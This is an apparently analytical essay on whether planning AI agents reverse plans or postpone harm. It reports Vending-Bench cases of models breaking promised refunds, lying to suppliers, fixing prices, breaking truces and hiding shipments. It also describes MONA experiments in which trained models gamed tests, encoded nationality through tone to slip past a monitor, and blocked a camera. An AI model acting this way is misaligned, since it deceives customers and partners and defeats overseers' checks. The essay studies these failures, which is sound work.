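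Questions asked in separate conversations can't reveal a plan reversal, because a model that starts each conversation afresh has no earlier plan to abandon. To test for a reversal, the experimenter would have to let the agent make a plan, bring the planned date closer without giving the agent new information, and check whether it still follows the plan.

Measuring the planning window requires a different test, in which the same harm follows the agent's first action after 2, 10 or 50 steps. If the agent avoids the harm at 10 steps but not at 50, its window might end somewhere in between, or it might be unable to predict that far ahead. Repeating the test with a prompt that states the harm and when it will occur would help to distinguish these explanations. An agent that now avoids the harm had trouble foreseeing it, while one that still ignores it gives it too little weight.

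## Do language-model agents break commitments or postpone harm in long tasks?

Some of the most detailed records of agents breaking their word come from a simulated vending machine business. Andon Labs, which tests how well AI agents run businesses, gives a model $500 and a machine in San Francisco to run for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and collects the cash. It can also keep notes and set reminders. The model owes $2 a day for the site, and the run ends early if it misses that payment for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers can write at any time to demand refunds.

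A full run of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs tells the model that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. In a second version, the Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other.

### A year with a fixed end

This scoring makes the test poorly suited to detecting the effects of a moving window. The year is a fixed lifetime in Lattimore and Hutter's sense. A dollar counts the same on any day, apart from what the model can earn by reinvesting it, and nothing counts after the last day. These weights never change, so an agent that exactly maximized the score would revise its plans only when it learned something new.

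A model that planned for the whole year would still neglect whatever came after it. Suppose a case of 24 drinks costs $36, the drinks sell for $2.15 each, and the vending machine sells two a day. If the business has no end date, the case brings in $51.60. With six days left, only 12 drinks would sell, for $25.80, so the model shouldn't buy the case. A model could plan from the first day to let the machine run empty in the last week, so an empty machine wouldn't by itself show time inconsistency. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists "endgame_plan" among the notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 kept, which suggests that at least one model prepared for the end.

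An agent can also escape a cost by putting it off until the year is over. Because the end date is fixed, the agent has to get the cost past it only once. The borrower who kept paying to postpone a debt had to do so every day, because the window kept moving.

### A refund for an expired Snickers

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished its simulated year with about $8,018 on average, a record at the time. According to Claude World, an unofficial site about Anthropic's models, the model promised $3.50 to a customer named Bonnie who had complained about an expired Snickers bar, but it never sent the money. Its reasoning included the words "Every dollar counts". *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* also mentions that the model falsely told a customer it had processed a refund.

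There are three ways to explain a broken promise:

- The promise was never sincere, and the agent meant to break it from the start.
- Circumstances changed, and the agent learned something that made keeping the promise a worse idea.
- The agent weighed the same facts differently later.

Only the last is a plan reversal.

Changed circumstances are unlikely to explain what happened with Bonnie's refund, because its cost was already clear when the model offered it. The business magazine Inc. reports that the model made the offer first and thought it over afterwards, which favours a change of mind. But a promise costs nothing and may stop a customer complaining, so a model that was only maximizing its balance would also promise and not pay. Telling these two explanations apart would require the model's reasoning from before the offer. The model may also have written a polite reply without deciding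 whether to pay.

If the model did change its plan, a moving window probably wasn't the cause. Suppose that paying Bonnie $3.50 would bring in $5 of extra business later. A present-biased agent with β = 0.5 halves the value of both amounts while they are in the future, to $1.75 and $2.50, so it sincerely promises to pay. When the payment is due, it compares the full $3.50 with $2.50 and keeps the money. A windowed agent would make the opposite switch. If the payment falls inside its window and the extra business doesn't, it refuses at first, then agrees to pay once the business enters the window.

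### Eleven broken truces

In July 2026 Andon Labs reported on an Arena contest between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Each model's task was to make more money than the others, and Sol won. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that across all the runs Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one of Sol's truces. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

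We can infer little about an agent's window from a breach of such a truce. Suppose customers at the location buy 30 drinks a day, always from the cheapest machine. While all three machines charge $2.15, each sells ten drinks and makes a profit of $6.50 a day. An operator that undercuts the others by a cent sells all 30 and makes $19.20, but the truce then ends and nobody makes a profit again. Keeping the truce today and undercutting tomorrow earns $25.70 in total, so an operator that expects the others to keep the truce always gains by waiting another day, as long as another day remains.

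| Operator | Plan when it agrees to the truce | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Window of one day | no plan beyond today | undercuts on the first day |
| Moving window of two or more days | undercut on the last day in the window | keeps waiting, and undercuts on the last day of the year |
| Plans for the whole year and trusts its rivals | undercut on the last day of the year | follows the plan |
| Plans for the whole year and expects its rivals to do the same | undercut on the first day | follows the plan |
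| Present-biased, with β = 0.5 | keep the truce for now | undercuts on the first day |

The fourth operator reasons backwards from the last day. Everyone will undercut then, so there is little to lose by undercutting the day before, and the same argument applies to every earlier day. The fifth operator prefers $19.20 today to $6.50 today plus $19.20 tomorrow, which it values at $16.10. It would make the same choice with any β below about 0.66.

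Two of these operators reverse their plans. The one with a moving window of two or more days plans to break a truce but then keeps it, and the present-biased one plans to keep a truce but then breaks it.

With a moving window of two days or more, this operator therefore keeps its commitment for almost the whole year, although every plan it makes ends with breaking it. The investor in the turnpike example did well for a similar reason, because it always planned to consume everything later and never did.

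Sol's breach matches the first, fourth and fifth rows. The one-day window is implausible because Sol orders stock days before it can sell it. Changed circumstances don't fit either, because Sol learned only that the others had accepted its own proposal. That leaves an insincere offer or an almost instant change of mind, and the speed makes insincerity more likely.

Opus 5's breaches are harder to classify. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes one deal with Kimi K3 that Opus 5 abandoned without telling Kimi for a week, while both rivals kept undercutting it. The silence suggests that the breach was deliberate, but it doesn't show whether Opus 5 had planned it from the start. In other cases a rival may have cut its price first, so Opus 5 may have been reacting to new information.

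The total of 11 breaches also doesn't account for how many agreements were made. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its Arena games. A model that makes more agreements has more to break. The dates of the breaches would be more informative than their number. If the breaches clustered in the last weeks of the year, and the cluster moved when Andon Labs changed the length of the year, the fixed end would be the likely cause.

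### Off the table, then back on it

The best candidate for a real change in how an agent weighs outcomes is Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model ruling out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price-fixing agreement to a rival called Owen because a price war was hurting both of them. It reasoned that the agreement could pass as "market stabilization", and that at worst Owen would ignore it. Andon Labs says the model went on to pursue price-fixing.

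Insincerity is a poor explanation here because Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing in its own reasoning, not in a message to someone it might want to deceive. Its original objection, that price-fixing is wrong and illegal, still applied during the price war, although the price war may have been new information and did make an agreement more profitable. The model seems to have given that objection less weight when its margins fell.

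If so, Fable 5 reversed its plan because the weights it gave to profit and law changed. The theory of moving windows instead attributes reversals to changes in the weights given to nearer and later dates. A change in the weights of profit and law could have reversed the plan even if Fable 5 had planned for the whole year throughout.

It could also have been chance. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on two occasions. If a model has a 3% chance of proposing price-fixing each time the question comes up, regardless of the date, it has a 95% chance of proposing it at least once in 100 times. Its record will then look as if the model changed its plan, even though the probability stayed the same. Restarting the simulation many times from the same two points and comparing how often the model proposes price-fixing at each would test this.

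The same arithmetic applies to good behaviour. In the September tests, Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and Andon Labs never saw it take part. That is a clear improvement on Opus 5, but a model with a 3% chance of colluding on each occasion would still have about a 40% chance of not colluding on any of thirty occasions.

Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in its five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and a larger share of its emails were about coordinating.

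Some agents keep these agreements. In one run that Andon Labs describes, Opus 4.8 agreed to fix prices, raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%, and later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". Keeping its word to competitors harmed its customers, so the number of broken truces is a poor measure of how much harm an agent does.

### Promises that drop out of the text

An agent can also break a promise by forgetting it. A year of trading produces far more text than a model can read at once, so the agent has to compact it by replacing the older part with a summary. If the summary leaves out a promised refund, the customer won't get the money.

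Andon Labs suspects that this kind of forgetting made Opus 4.8 worse at business. At its highest reasoning setting, the model wrote about five times as much reasoning as at the next setting down, which led to more than twice as many compactions, and it earned less. The comparison is suggestive, but the extra reasoning may have harmed the model's decisions in other ways.

The model's notes could help distinguish forgetting a plan from reversing it. Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. Some versions probably reflected new information, and others may have just repeated the previous one. A researcher could compare each version with the one before and check what new information the model had received in between. If the plan changed without new information while the old plan was still in the text, that would be good evidence of a reversal.

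Andon Labs already applies a similar test to lies. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was still in the text the model could read, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. For example, Opus 5.5 paid a supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later, it told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

In the September runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. The same test would help explain this newer case. If the promise was no longer in the text available to the model when it sold the stock, that is enough to explain the sale. If the promise was still there, the model either never planned to withdraw the stock or changed its plan.

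Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. In 2025 Rauno Arike, Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing goals. All the models drifted to some degree. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting. This result is a weak guide to today's models, which are much stronger, and to tasks as long as a year of Vending-Bench, which takes 60 to 100 million tokens.

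The drift was accompanied by a tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the text, which grew as the text got longer. This tendency depends on how much has already happened, whereas the effect of a moving window depends on how far away the consequences are. A long record might therefore make an agent drift even if every consequence of its actions were immediate.

### Harm that never enters the score

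Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. TechFeed adds that Opus 5 ignored complaints instead of making false promises of refunds as Opus 4.6 had. In one run, it reasoned that this would save money and tokens, since there was no clear penalty.

So Opus 5 didn't break a promise to these customers or postpone a cost. Their losses never counted toward the score, so a longer window would have given the model no more reason to pay the refunds. A penalty for unpaid refunds would have given it a reason, but only if the penalty came before the end of the year.

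The models could also email a manager, but TechRepublic reports that every message received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. An agent that learns this during the year and then stops reporting problems may be responding sensibly to new information rather than reversing a plan.

Agents didn't need to refuse refunds to win, since Sol paid out its $655 in refunds and still came first. Similarly, in later results on Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra has the highest average balance, at about $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, but it lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for.

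xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes, as a standing policy, that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. That is the opposite of a plan reversal, because the model chose a dishonest rule and recorded it for later use. A test of time consistency would find nothing wrong with an agent that followed this rule all year.

None of these Vending-Bench runs varies only the time a harm takes to arrive. The reports describe agents that refuse, conceal and lie, but the runs can't show whether an agent would pay to postpone a cost. Andon Labs could test this by adding a supplier that offers to postpone a bill for a small fee, as the lender did for the borrower. The test would vary the length of the delay and put every due date well before the end of the year. An agent that kept paying for a delay that wasn't worth the fee would be deferring a cost in the sense meant here, and the delay at which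 it stopped paying would give a rough estimate of its window.

### Customers who don't exist

The agents often recognize that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If a model thinks the customers aren't real, its broken promise may be weak evidence of how it would treat a real customer.

Its successor, Fable 5.2, recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on findings that Andon Labs posted in November. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customer complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished twelfth.

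This suspicion also makes plan reversals harder to identify. If a model comes to believe halfway through the year that it is being tested, and then drops a promise to a customer, the change counts as a response to what the model takes to be new information, even though nothing in the simulated business has changed.

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that the misconduct matters even though it was simulated. According to TechFeed's summary of his argument, people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can tell a benchmark from a real business equally well. A model might treat a real customer as part of a test, or behave well in a test because it expects someone to check. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down collusion because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks it usually refused out of fear of the consequences. The older Claude Sonnet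 4.5 more often gave ethical reasons. An agent that keeps its word only because it fears a penalty will do so only if it looks far enough ahead to foresee that penalty.

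## What would make such an agent keep to its plans, and should it?

A designer can stop an agent from reversing its plans either by changing how it plans, so that it no longer has a reason to reverse, or by holding it to a plan after its preferences have changed. Both methods have drawbacks, which are worth accepting only if reversing a plan is a fault.

### Paying to switch and switch back

The usual argument that time inconsistency is a fault is that a trader could exploit the agent with what philosophers call a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes one for someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They start with A, swap it for C, swap C for B, and then pay a small sum to get A back, which leaves them where they started but with less money.

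A trader can profit from a windowed agent because its preferences change between days, even though they don't form a loop on any single day. Suppose the agent with H = 3 and γ = 0.9 holds a ticket for a reward of 1 on Thursday. On Monday the trader offers to swap this for a ticket worth 0.5 on Wednesday, for a fee of 0.3. Thursday is outside the window, so the agent values its own ticket at 0 and the Wednesday ticket at 0.41, and it pays. On Tuesday it values the Thursday ticket at 0.81 and the Wednesday ticket at 0.45, so it pays another 0.3 to swap back.

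The argument from this loss to a charge of irrationality has five premises:

1. The agent's preference between the tickets changes, and no news causes the change.
2. An agent that prefers one ticket to another will pay a small fee to swap.
3. The agent judges each offer separately.
4. It ends with the ticket it started with, minus the fees, which is worse by Monday's weights and by Tuesday's.
5. A rational agent doesn't let a trader who knows no more than it does lead it into a certain loss.

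The trader can do this only once with any pair of dates, but a new date enters the window every day, so the trader can come back with new tickets.

An agent with foresight can reject the third premise. If it knows on Monday that it will swap back on Tuesday, the first swap gains it nothing, so it refuses and keeps its money. *Money Pump with Foresight* makes the same point about preferences that form a loop: an agent can avoid the standard pump by reasoning backwards from the last offer. But the paper also presents a newer pump that foresight can't stop, because the exploiter is persistent.

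With foresight, the agent would pay up to 0.41 on Monday for a Wednesday ticket that it could never swap back, to keep itself from undoing the trade on Tuesday. A consistent agent would never pay for that restriction. This is weaker evidence of irrationality than the pump, because the purchase is a loss by Tuesday's weights but still a gain by Monday's.

### One moment at a time

The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects the fifth premise. He argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that rationality applies to a person at a moment, or "time-slice", and that two time-slices of one person are related much as two different people are. If Ann pays 0.3 to swap a ticket and Bob then pays 0.3 to swap it back, the trader gains 0.6, but neither of them has been irrational. On this view, Monday's agent and Tuesday's agent are in the same position as Ann and Bob.

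In his doctoral thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) adds that a theory of practical rationality should judge decisions rather than the actions that follow from them. He uses this to reject money-pump arguments, which start from claims about how a rational agent would behave over time. The windowed agent makes two decisions, each correct by its weights at the time, and never decides to pay 0.6 for its own ticket.

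The dispute is about whether rationality has any rules that an agent can break only over time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* calls such a rule irreducibly diachronic if someone can break it without breaking any rule about a single moment. A ban on plan reversal would be one such rule. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, accepts Hedden's view and so doubts that rationality requires consistency over time.

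Some philosophers think at least one such rule survives. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) proposes a requirement to fill in the details of a partial plan. Someone who plans to visit Paris in June has to book a train at some point, though not booking it on any particular day may be reasonable. Abelard Podgorski objected in 2016 that reasoning takes time and that we judge it as a process. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that Podgorski's cases are unconvincing, but allows that there might be rules for such processes if those rules derive from more basic ones about single moments.

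Ordinary preferences also change with the date, and many people see nothing wrong with this. Derek Parfit imagined a patient who would rather have had a long, painful operation yesterday than face a shorter one today. Before either date, the patient would presumably choose the shorter one. Parfit thought it permissible to prefer the longer operation once it was in the past. Dougherty, in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, shares this intuition but has come to doubt it, partly because people who follow it have different preferences at different times.

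The philosopher Edward McClennen, unlike Hedden, defended resolute choice, in which an agent follows a plan because it adopted it, even if another option later looks better. He argued on practical grounds that a resolute agent gets the benefit of its plan without paying anyone to enforce it, and so does better than a sophisticated agent, which gives up on any plan it expects to abandon. Critics doubt that a rational agent can choose an option it now likes less merely because it once planned to. An artificial agent may not face this difficulty, since a designer can program it to carry out stored plans.

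But a windowed agent's first plan is often not worth keeping. The table compares what happened to four agents from earlier examples with what would have happened if they had kept their first plans.

| Agent | Keeps its first plan | Re-plans at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a growing reward, H = 2 | collects 2/3 | collects nothing |
| Workshop manager, H = 3 | opens after a day's delay | never opens |
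| Householder with a pipe, H = 4 | does nothing, and the burst costs 5 | wraps the pipe for 3 |
| Investor, H = 3 | consumes all the capital in three steps | gets almost the best long-run consumption |

The first two agents do better with a resolute policy and the last two do much worse. A hyperbolic discounter's early plan at least takes every date into account. The windowed householder made Monday's plan without knowing or caring about Friday, so there is little reason to keep to it unless the householder cares only about the four days it covers. If the window is only a shortcut, improving the plans usually makes more sense than enforcing them.

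### Putting a value on what comes after

The most direct improvement is to add a terminal value to the score inside the window. An exact terminal value equals the best total the agent could achieve from the state in which the plan ends. With an exact value, the plan with the highest combined score is the best over the whole future, so the agent's first action is the best one available. The same is true when the agent re-plans after the next step, and with ordinary geometric discounting it has no reason to reverse its plan.

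If the terminal value were exact, the borrower who kept paying a fee of 1 to postpone a debt of 10 would repay on Friday, because the borrower would still count the debt after postponing it.

The terminal value can be slightly wrong here, but not by much. If it includes the postponed debt at 95% of its true size, the borrower still repays. At 90%, paying the fee looks cheaper again (7.96 against 8.15 for repaying), and the borrower goes back to paying it every day. A small error can therefore do a lot of damage when the agent faces the same choice repeatedly.

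Kunisch and Pfeiffer (2018), in *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control*, measure the effect of such errors for controllers that return a disturbed system to rest. Their terminal value is a polynomial of order k that approximates the exact value near the resting state. If the window has length T and the controller re-plans at intervals of τ (tau), the error in its actions is at most proportional to

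e^(−λ(T − τ) − λkT) × y^k,

where y is the starting distance from rest and λ (lambda) is the rate at which the system settles under the best possible control. Lengthening the window by 1/λ divides this limit by e^(k+1), which is about 20 for k = 2. With no terminal value, the corresponding limit shrinks by a factor of about 7. So a longer window helps either way, but it helps more when the terminal value is good.

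This guarantee holds only near the resting state and only if the window and the interval between plans are long enough. A more basic difficulty is that, in practice, the designer has to estimate the terminal value of each state. An agent that knew the exact values would already have solved the problem over an unlimited future and could plan one step at a time. The estimate is likely to be worst in an unfamiliar situation, where a short window is most dangerous.

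### Requiring a safe ending

A terminal constraint, which forbids any plan that doesn't end in an approved state, asks for less knowledge.

If today's plan ends in a state where the agent can safely remain, tomorrow the agent can follow the rest of that plan and then stay there for one more step. Requiring every plan to end in such a state therefore ensures that the agent always has at least one permitted plan, as long as its model is right and nothing unexpected happens.

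The drawback is that the agent must be able to reach an approved state within every window. In *Primal or Dual Terminal Constraints in Economic MPC?*, Faulwasser and Zanon (2020) compare three rules for how plans end, using a simulated reactor that turns a substance A into a substance B. The first rule requires every plan to end exactly at the best steady state, and the second lets plans end anywhere. The third also lets plans end anywhere, but gives them a credit of 100 for each unit of A left at the end and 200 for each unit of B. These credits are a very simple terminal value, equal to what a little more of each substance is worth at the best steady state.

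| How plans end | Shortest window that works | Final distance from the best state |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the best state | 7 steps | 0 |
| Anywhere | 1 step, but only roughly | under 0.06 with 1 step, under 0.005 with 10 |
| Anywhere, with a credit for what is left | 1 step | 0 |

With a window of fewer than seven steps, the constrained controller has no permitted plan from some starting points, even though it could eventually reach the best state from them. The credit avoids this problem because it changes the score without forbidding anything. But it only removes the incentive to use everything up. It wouldn't stop a car from driving so fast that it can't avoid a tree, so a designer who wants to prevent a particular disaster still needs a constraint.

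A terminal constraint also doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever do what its plans end with, only that it can. The agent that waited forever for a growing reward always planned to stop at the next step. If its designer had required every plan to end with stopping, all its plans would have met the requirement, and it would still have collected nothing.

### Letting the weights fade

Another remedy is to remove the sudden drop in weight at the edge of the window. In *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation*, Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues (2022) weight the step k steps ahead by (H − k)/H, where H is the length of the window. The days of a three-day plan then have weights of 1, 0.67 and 0.33.

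This is enough to get the workshop opened. Its manager could start at once, with costs of 1, 0.8 and 1.1, or wait a day, with costs of 1, 1 and 0.8. Waiting was cheaper by 0.1 without the fading weights, but with them starting at once costs 1.90 and waiting costs 1.93, so the manager starts. The manager also starts at once with every longer window, because the last day now has too little weight to change the first day's decision.

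The manager could also have solved the problem by carrying out two days of each plan, but that requires knowing that the best routine repeats every two days. Fading weights don't require this knowledge. Schwenkel and colleagues prove that, under fairly standard conditions, the agent's average cost approaches the best possible as the window gets longer.

They also simulated an oscillator whose best routine repeats every six steps. With equal weights and a window of 15, 21 or 27 steps, the controller stayed at its starting point forever. With fading weights, it reached the best average cost at every window of 15 steps or more. A controller that carried out six steps of each plan needed a window of only 11 steps, but for most window lengths it performed worse before reaching the routine, because it carried out the poor first steps of its early plans.

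The drawback of fading weights is that they also make harm inside the window count for less. In the second version of the workshop, where the manager can skip maintenance on the last day of a plan, the manager still waits forever with a four-day window (2.325 against 2.35 for starting at once), and needs a window of at least five days to avoid this.

Fading weights don't help the borrower. With a five-day window and no other discounting, Friday's repayment has a weight of only 0.2, so it counts as 2, and the borrower still prefers to pay a fee of 1 to delay it. The borrower stops paying fees once the window is longer than 14 days under equal weights, or 15 days under fading weights. Fading weights work when the temptation comes from how the plan ends, but not when it comes from the chance to delay a large harm beyond the window.

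The agent also remains time-inconsistent by Lattimore and Hutter's test, because its weights move with the agent and aren't geometric. With H = 4, the weight of one date relative to the date before it rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75 as the agent gets closer to both dates. The agent still reverses plans, but its preferences change in several small steps instead of one large one.

### Fixing the end date

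A fixed end date makes the agent fully consistent, but the agent then ignores every day after that date. The householder with a moving four-day window wrapped the pipe once the window included Friday's frost. A householder whose plans all end on Thursday never reverses a plan, but also never accounts for the frost, so the pipe bursts.

The problem is worse for harms that build up slowly, because the agent has good reason to postpone as many of them as possible until after the period ends. Starting a new period the next day would make the agent take those harms into account, but it would also bring back the reversals. The agent would keep to its plans within each period but change them when a new one began.

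### A game between successive selves

The remaining remedies do not alter the agent's changing weights. A sophisticated agent can treat each of its later selves as a separate player in a game. Lattimore and Hutter give the game one player for each step. Each player chooses only the action at its own step and judges the whole sequence of rewards by its own weights.

One of their examples has three steps, which the first self weights 2, 1 and 2. The second self gives the second step a weight of 3 and the third step a weight of 1. The first self can take a reward of 4 and finish, or take a reward of 1 and leave the next choice to the second self. The second self can then take a reward of 3 immediately, or take 1 and then 3 at the last step.

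We can solve the game by starting with the second self. Taking 3 immediately is worth 3 × 3 = 9, and the slower option is worth 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6, so the second self takes the 3. Knowing this, the first self can work out what each choice would lead to.

| First self | What it does | Value by its own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | continues, expecting 1, 1 and 3, but gets 1 and 3 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 |
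| Sophisticated | takes the 4 and finishes | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Able to bind the second self | continues, and gets 1, 1 and 3 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9 |

The naive agent aims for 9 and gets 5. The sophisticated agent settles for 8, because it knows that it can't have the 9.

A solution to such a game, called a subgame-perfect equilibrium, is a policy that no single self would gain by abandoning at its own step, whatever has happened before. If the game has a last step, working backwards from it always finds a solution. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a solution also exists when the game goes on forever, provided that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations and that the distant future matters less and less. They cut the game off after more and more steps, solve each shorter game, and show that some sequence of these solutions converges to a policy that solves the endless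 game.

There may be several solutions, and they can differ in value. The two-step agent with the growing reward has exactly two. If its next self will stop, the present self should wait, because the next reward is larger. If its next self will wait, the present self should stop, because any later reward is outside its window. So the selves must alternate between stopping and waiting. The agent collects 1/2 if the odd-numbered selves stop and 2/3 if the even-numbered ones do. The first self would prefer the second solution, but the theory includes no account of how the later selves come to agree on it. Lattimore and Hutter treat this as another reason to use consistent weights from the start.

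Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015), in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, suggest choosing by starting with what the agent would do naively, finding the best reply to that at every moment, and repeating this with each new reply until nothing changes. They prove that this process converges under certain conditions for hyperbolic discounters and other agents whose impatience falls with distance. A moving window doesn't fit their assumptions. For the two-step agent, the best reply to always waiting is to always stop, and vice versa, so the process never ends.

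A sophisticated agent also has to know how its weights will change at every later step. To predict what its next self will do, it has to consider everything in that self's window, which reaches one step further than its own, and each later self's window reaches further still. An agent that uses a window to save computing time would therefore lose most of the saving.

### Binding the later self

In the three-step example, a binding agreement would raise the first self's result from 8 to 9, so the first self would accept a loss of up to 1 to get it. A commitment device is anything that binds the agent in this way, such as a contract, a lock, or a deposit that the agent loses if it abandons the plan.

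Huang and Nguyen-Huu give the example of a smoker who discounts hyperbolically. The effort of quitting grows by about 65% a year, and a smoker who never quits faces a burden at the end of life equal to the effort quitting would have taken by then. Quitting in a year always looks best, because it feels like 0.82 times the effort of quitting today. The smoker therefore keeps putting it off, and after ten years the burden is 148 times the effort of quitting at the start. A contract to quit after one year would limit it to 1.65 times.

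The smoker in this example learns nothing new in those ten years. When new information can arrive, a contract may force the agent to do something that no longer makes sense. Suppose that the last reward of 3 in the three-step example disappears with probability p, and that the agent finds out just before the second step. If it does disappear, a bound agent still has to take the slower option and gets only 1 and 1, which is worth 3 to the first self. The contract is therefore worth 9 − 6p on average, and it beats taking the 4 at once only if p is less than 1/6.

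A contract does better if it releases the second self when the last reward disappears. The second self then takes the 3, and the first self gets 5 instead of 3. This contract is worth 9 − 4p, so it is worth signing if p is less than 1/4. But someone has to check that the reward is gone. If the second self can declare it gone without proof, it will always do so, and the first self will get 5 every time.

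For a machine, the simplest commitment is to carry out more of each plan before making another. But a drone committed to ten steps can't respond to a gust at the second. A designer can reduce this risk by writing the plan as a rule that covers foreseeable events, though the rule won't cover unforeseen ones. Even when nothing unexpected happens, the error limit that Kunisch and Pfeiffer derive grows by a factor of about 2.7 for every 1/λ added to the interval between plans.

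### The case for a short window

All these remedies are meant to extend an agent's foresight or make it behave as if it had more. Some AI safety researchers want to limit foresight instead, because an agent that looks far ahead can carry out a long scheme that its designers don't want and might not notice.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method based on this idea. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In reinforcement learning, an agent may learn to collect a badly designed reward without doing what the designer wanted, which is called reward hacking. MONA is meant to prevent hacks that need more than one step, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting its absence.

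In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts each action to increase all the rewards that follow it. With MONA, each action only has to increase

the immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is likely to be later. In the terms used for controllers, this is a window of one step with a terminal value that someone else supplies. The training gives the agent no reason to prepare a trick whose reward comes at a later step. Farquhar and colleagues prove a formal version of this, in which the agent has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval but none to influence later ones.

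The short window applies to training. The trained agent can still do things that make sense only in the long run, because it has learned to take the actions that the overseer expects to turn out well.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings designed to encourage reward hacking. Both methods used the same rewards, so they differed only in how far ahead they optimized.

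In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad programs could pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did poorly on better tests the researchers had kept back. With MONA, it had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

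In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

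The third was a small grid world in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the training looked, and longer horizons led to more hacking. When the overseer's approval was noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it succeeded without hacking at some range of horizons. *MONA three month later*, an update from the same researchers, describes changing the horizon as a way to move gradually between ordinary reinforcement learning and something close to the usual training on human ratings, which also rewards one response at a time.

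The results are clear, but the first two tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three tasks so that hacking would be rewarded. They also told the programming model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for training to improve it.

### What the overseer doesn't foresee

Under MONA, the overseer, rather than the agent, has to foresee harm. If the overseer doesn't realise that an action will cause harm in fifty steps, neither the approval nor any other part of the training will reflect that harm.

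Letting the approval depend on what actually happens, the obvious correction, brings the hacking back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The model soon learned to convey nationality to the copy through its tone. The overseer therefore has to judge beforehand whether a plan looks good. *MONA three month later* warns that even a very accurate forecast, such as one from a prediction market, could reintroduce the problem, because the forecast would include the benefits of a trick the overseer hadn't understood.

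It's also unclear how well the method works when the approval comes from an imperfect learned model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in the grid world.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

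The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released. In the third row, the agent didn't hack, but it also usually failed to do anything useful, which makes the zero less impressive. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, while the original runs used about a million, so the poor result may come from too little training rather than from the learned approval.

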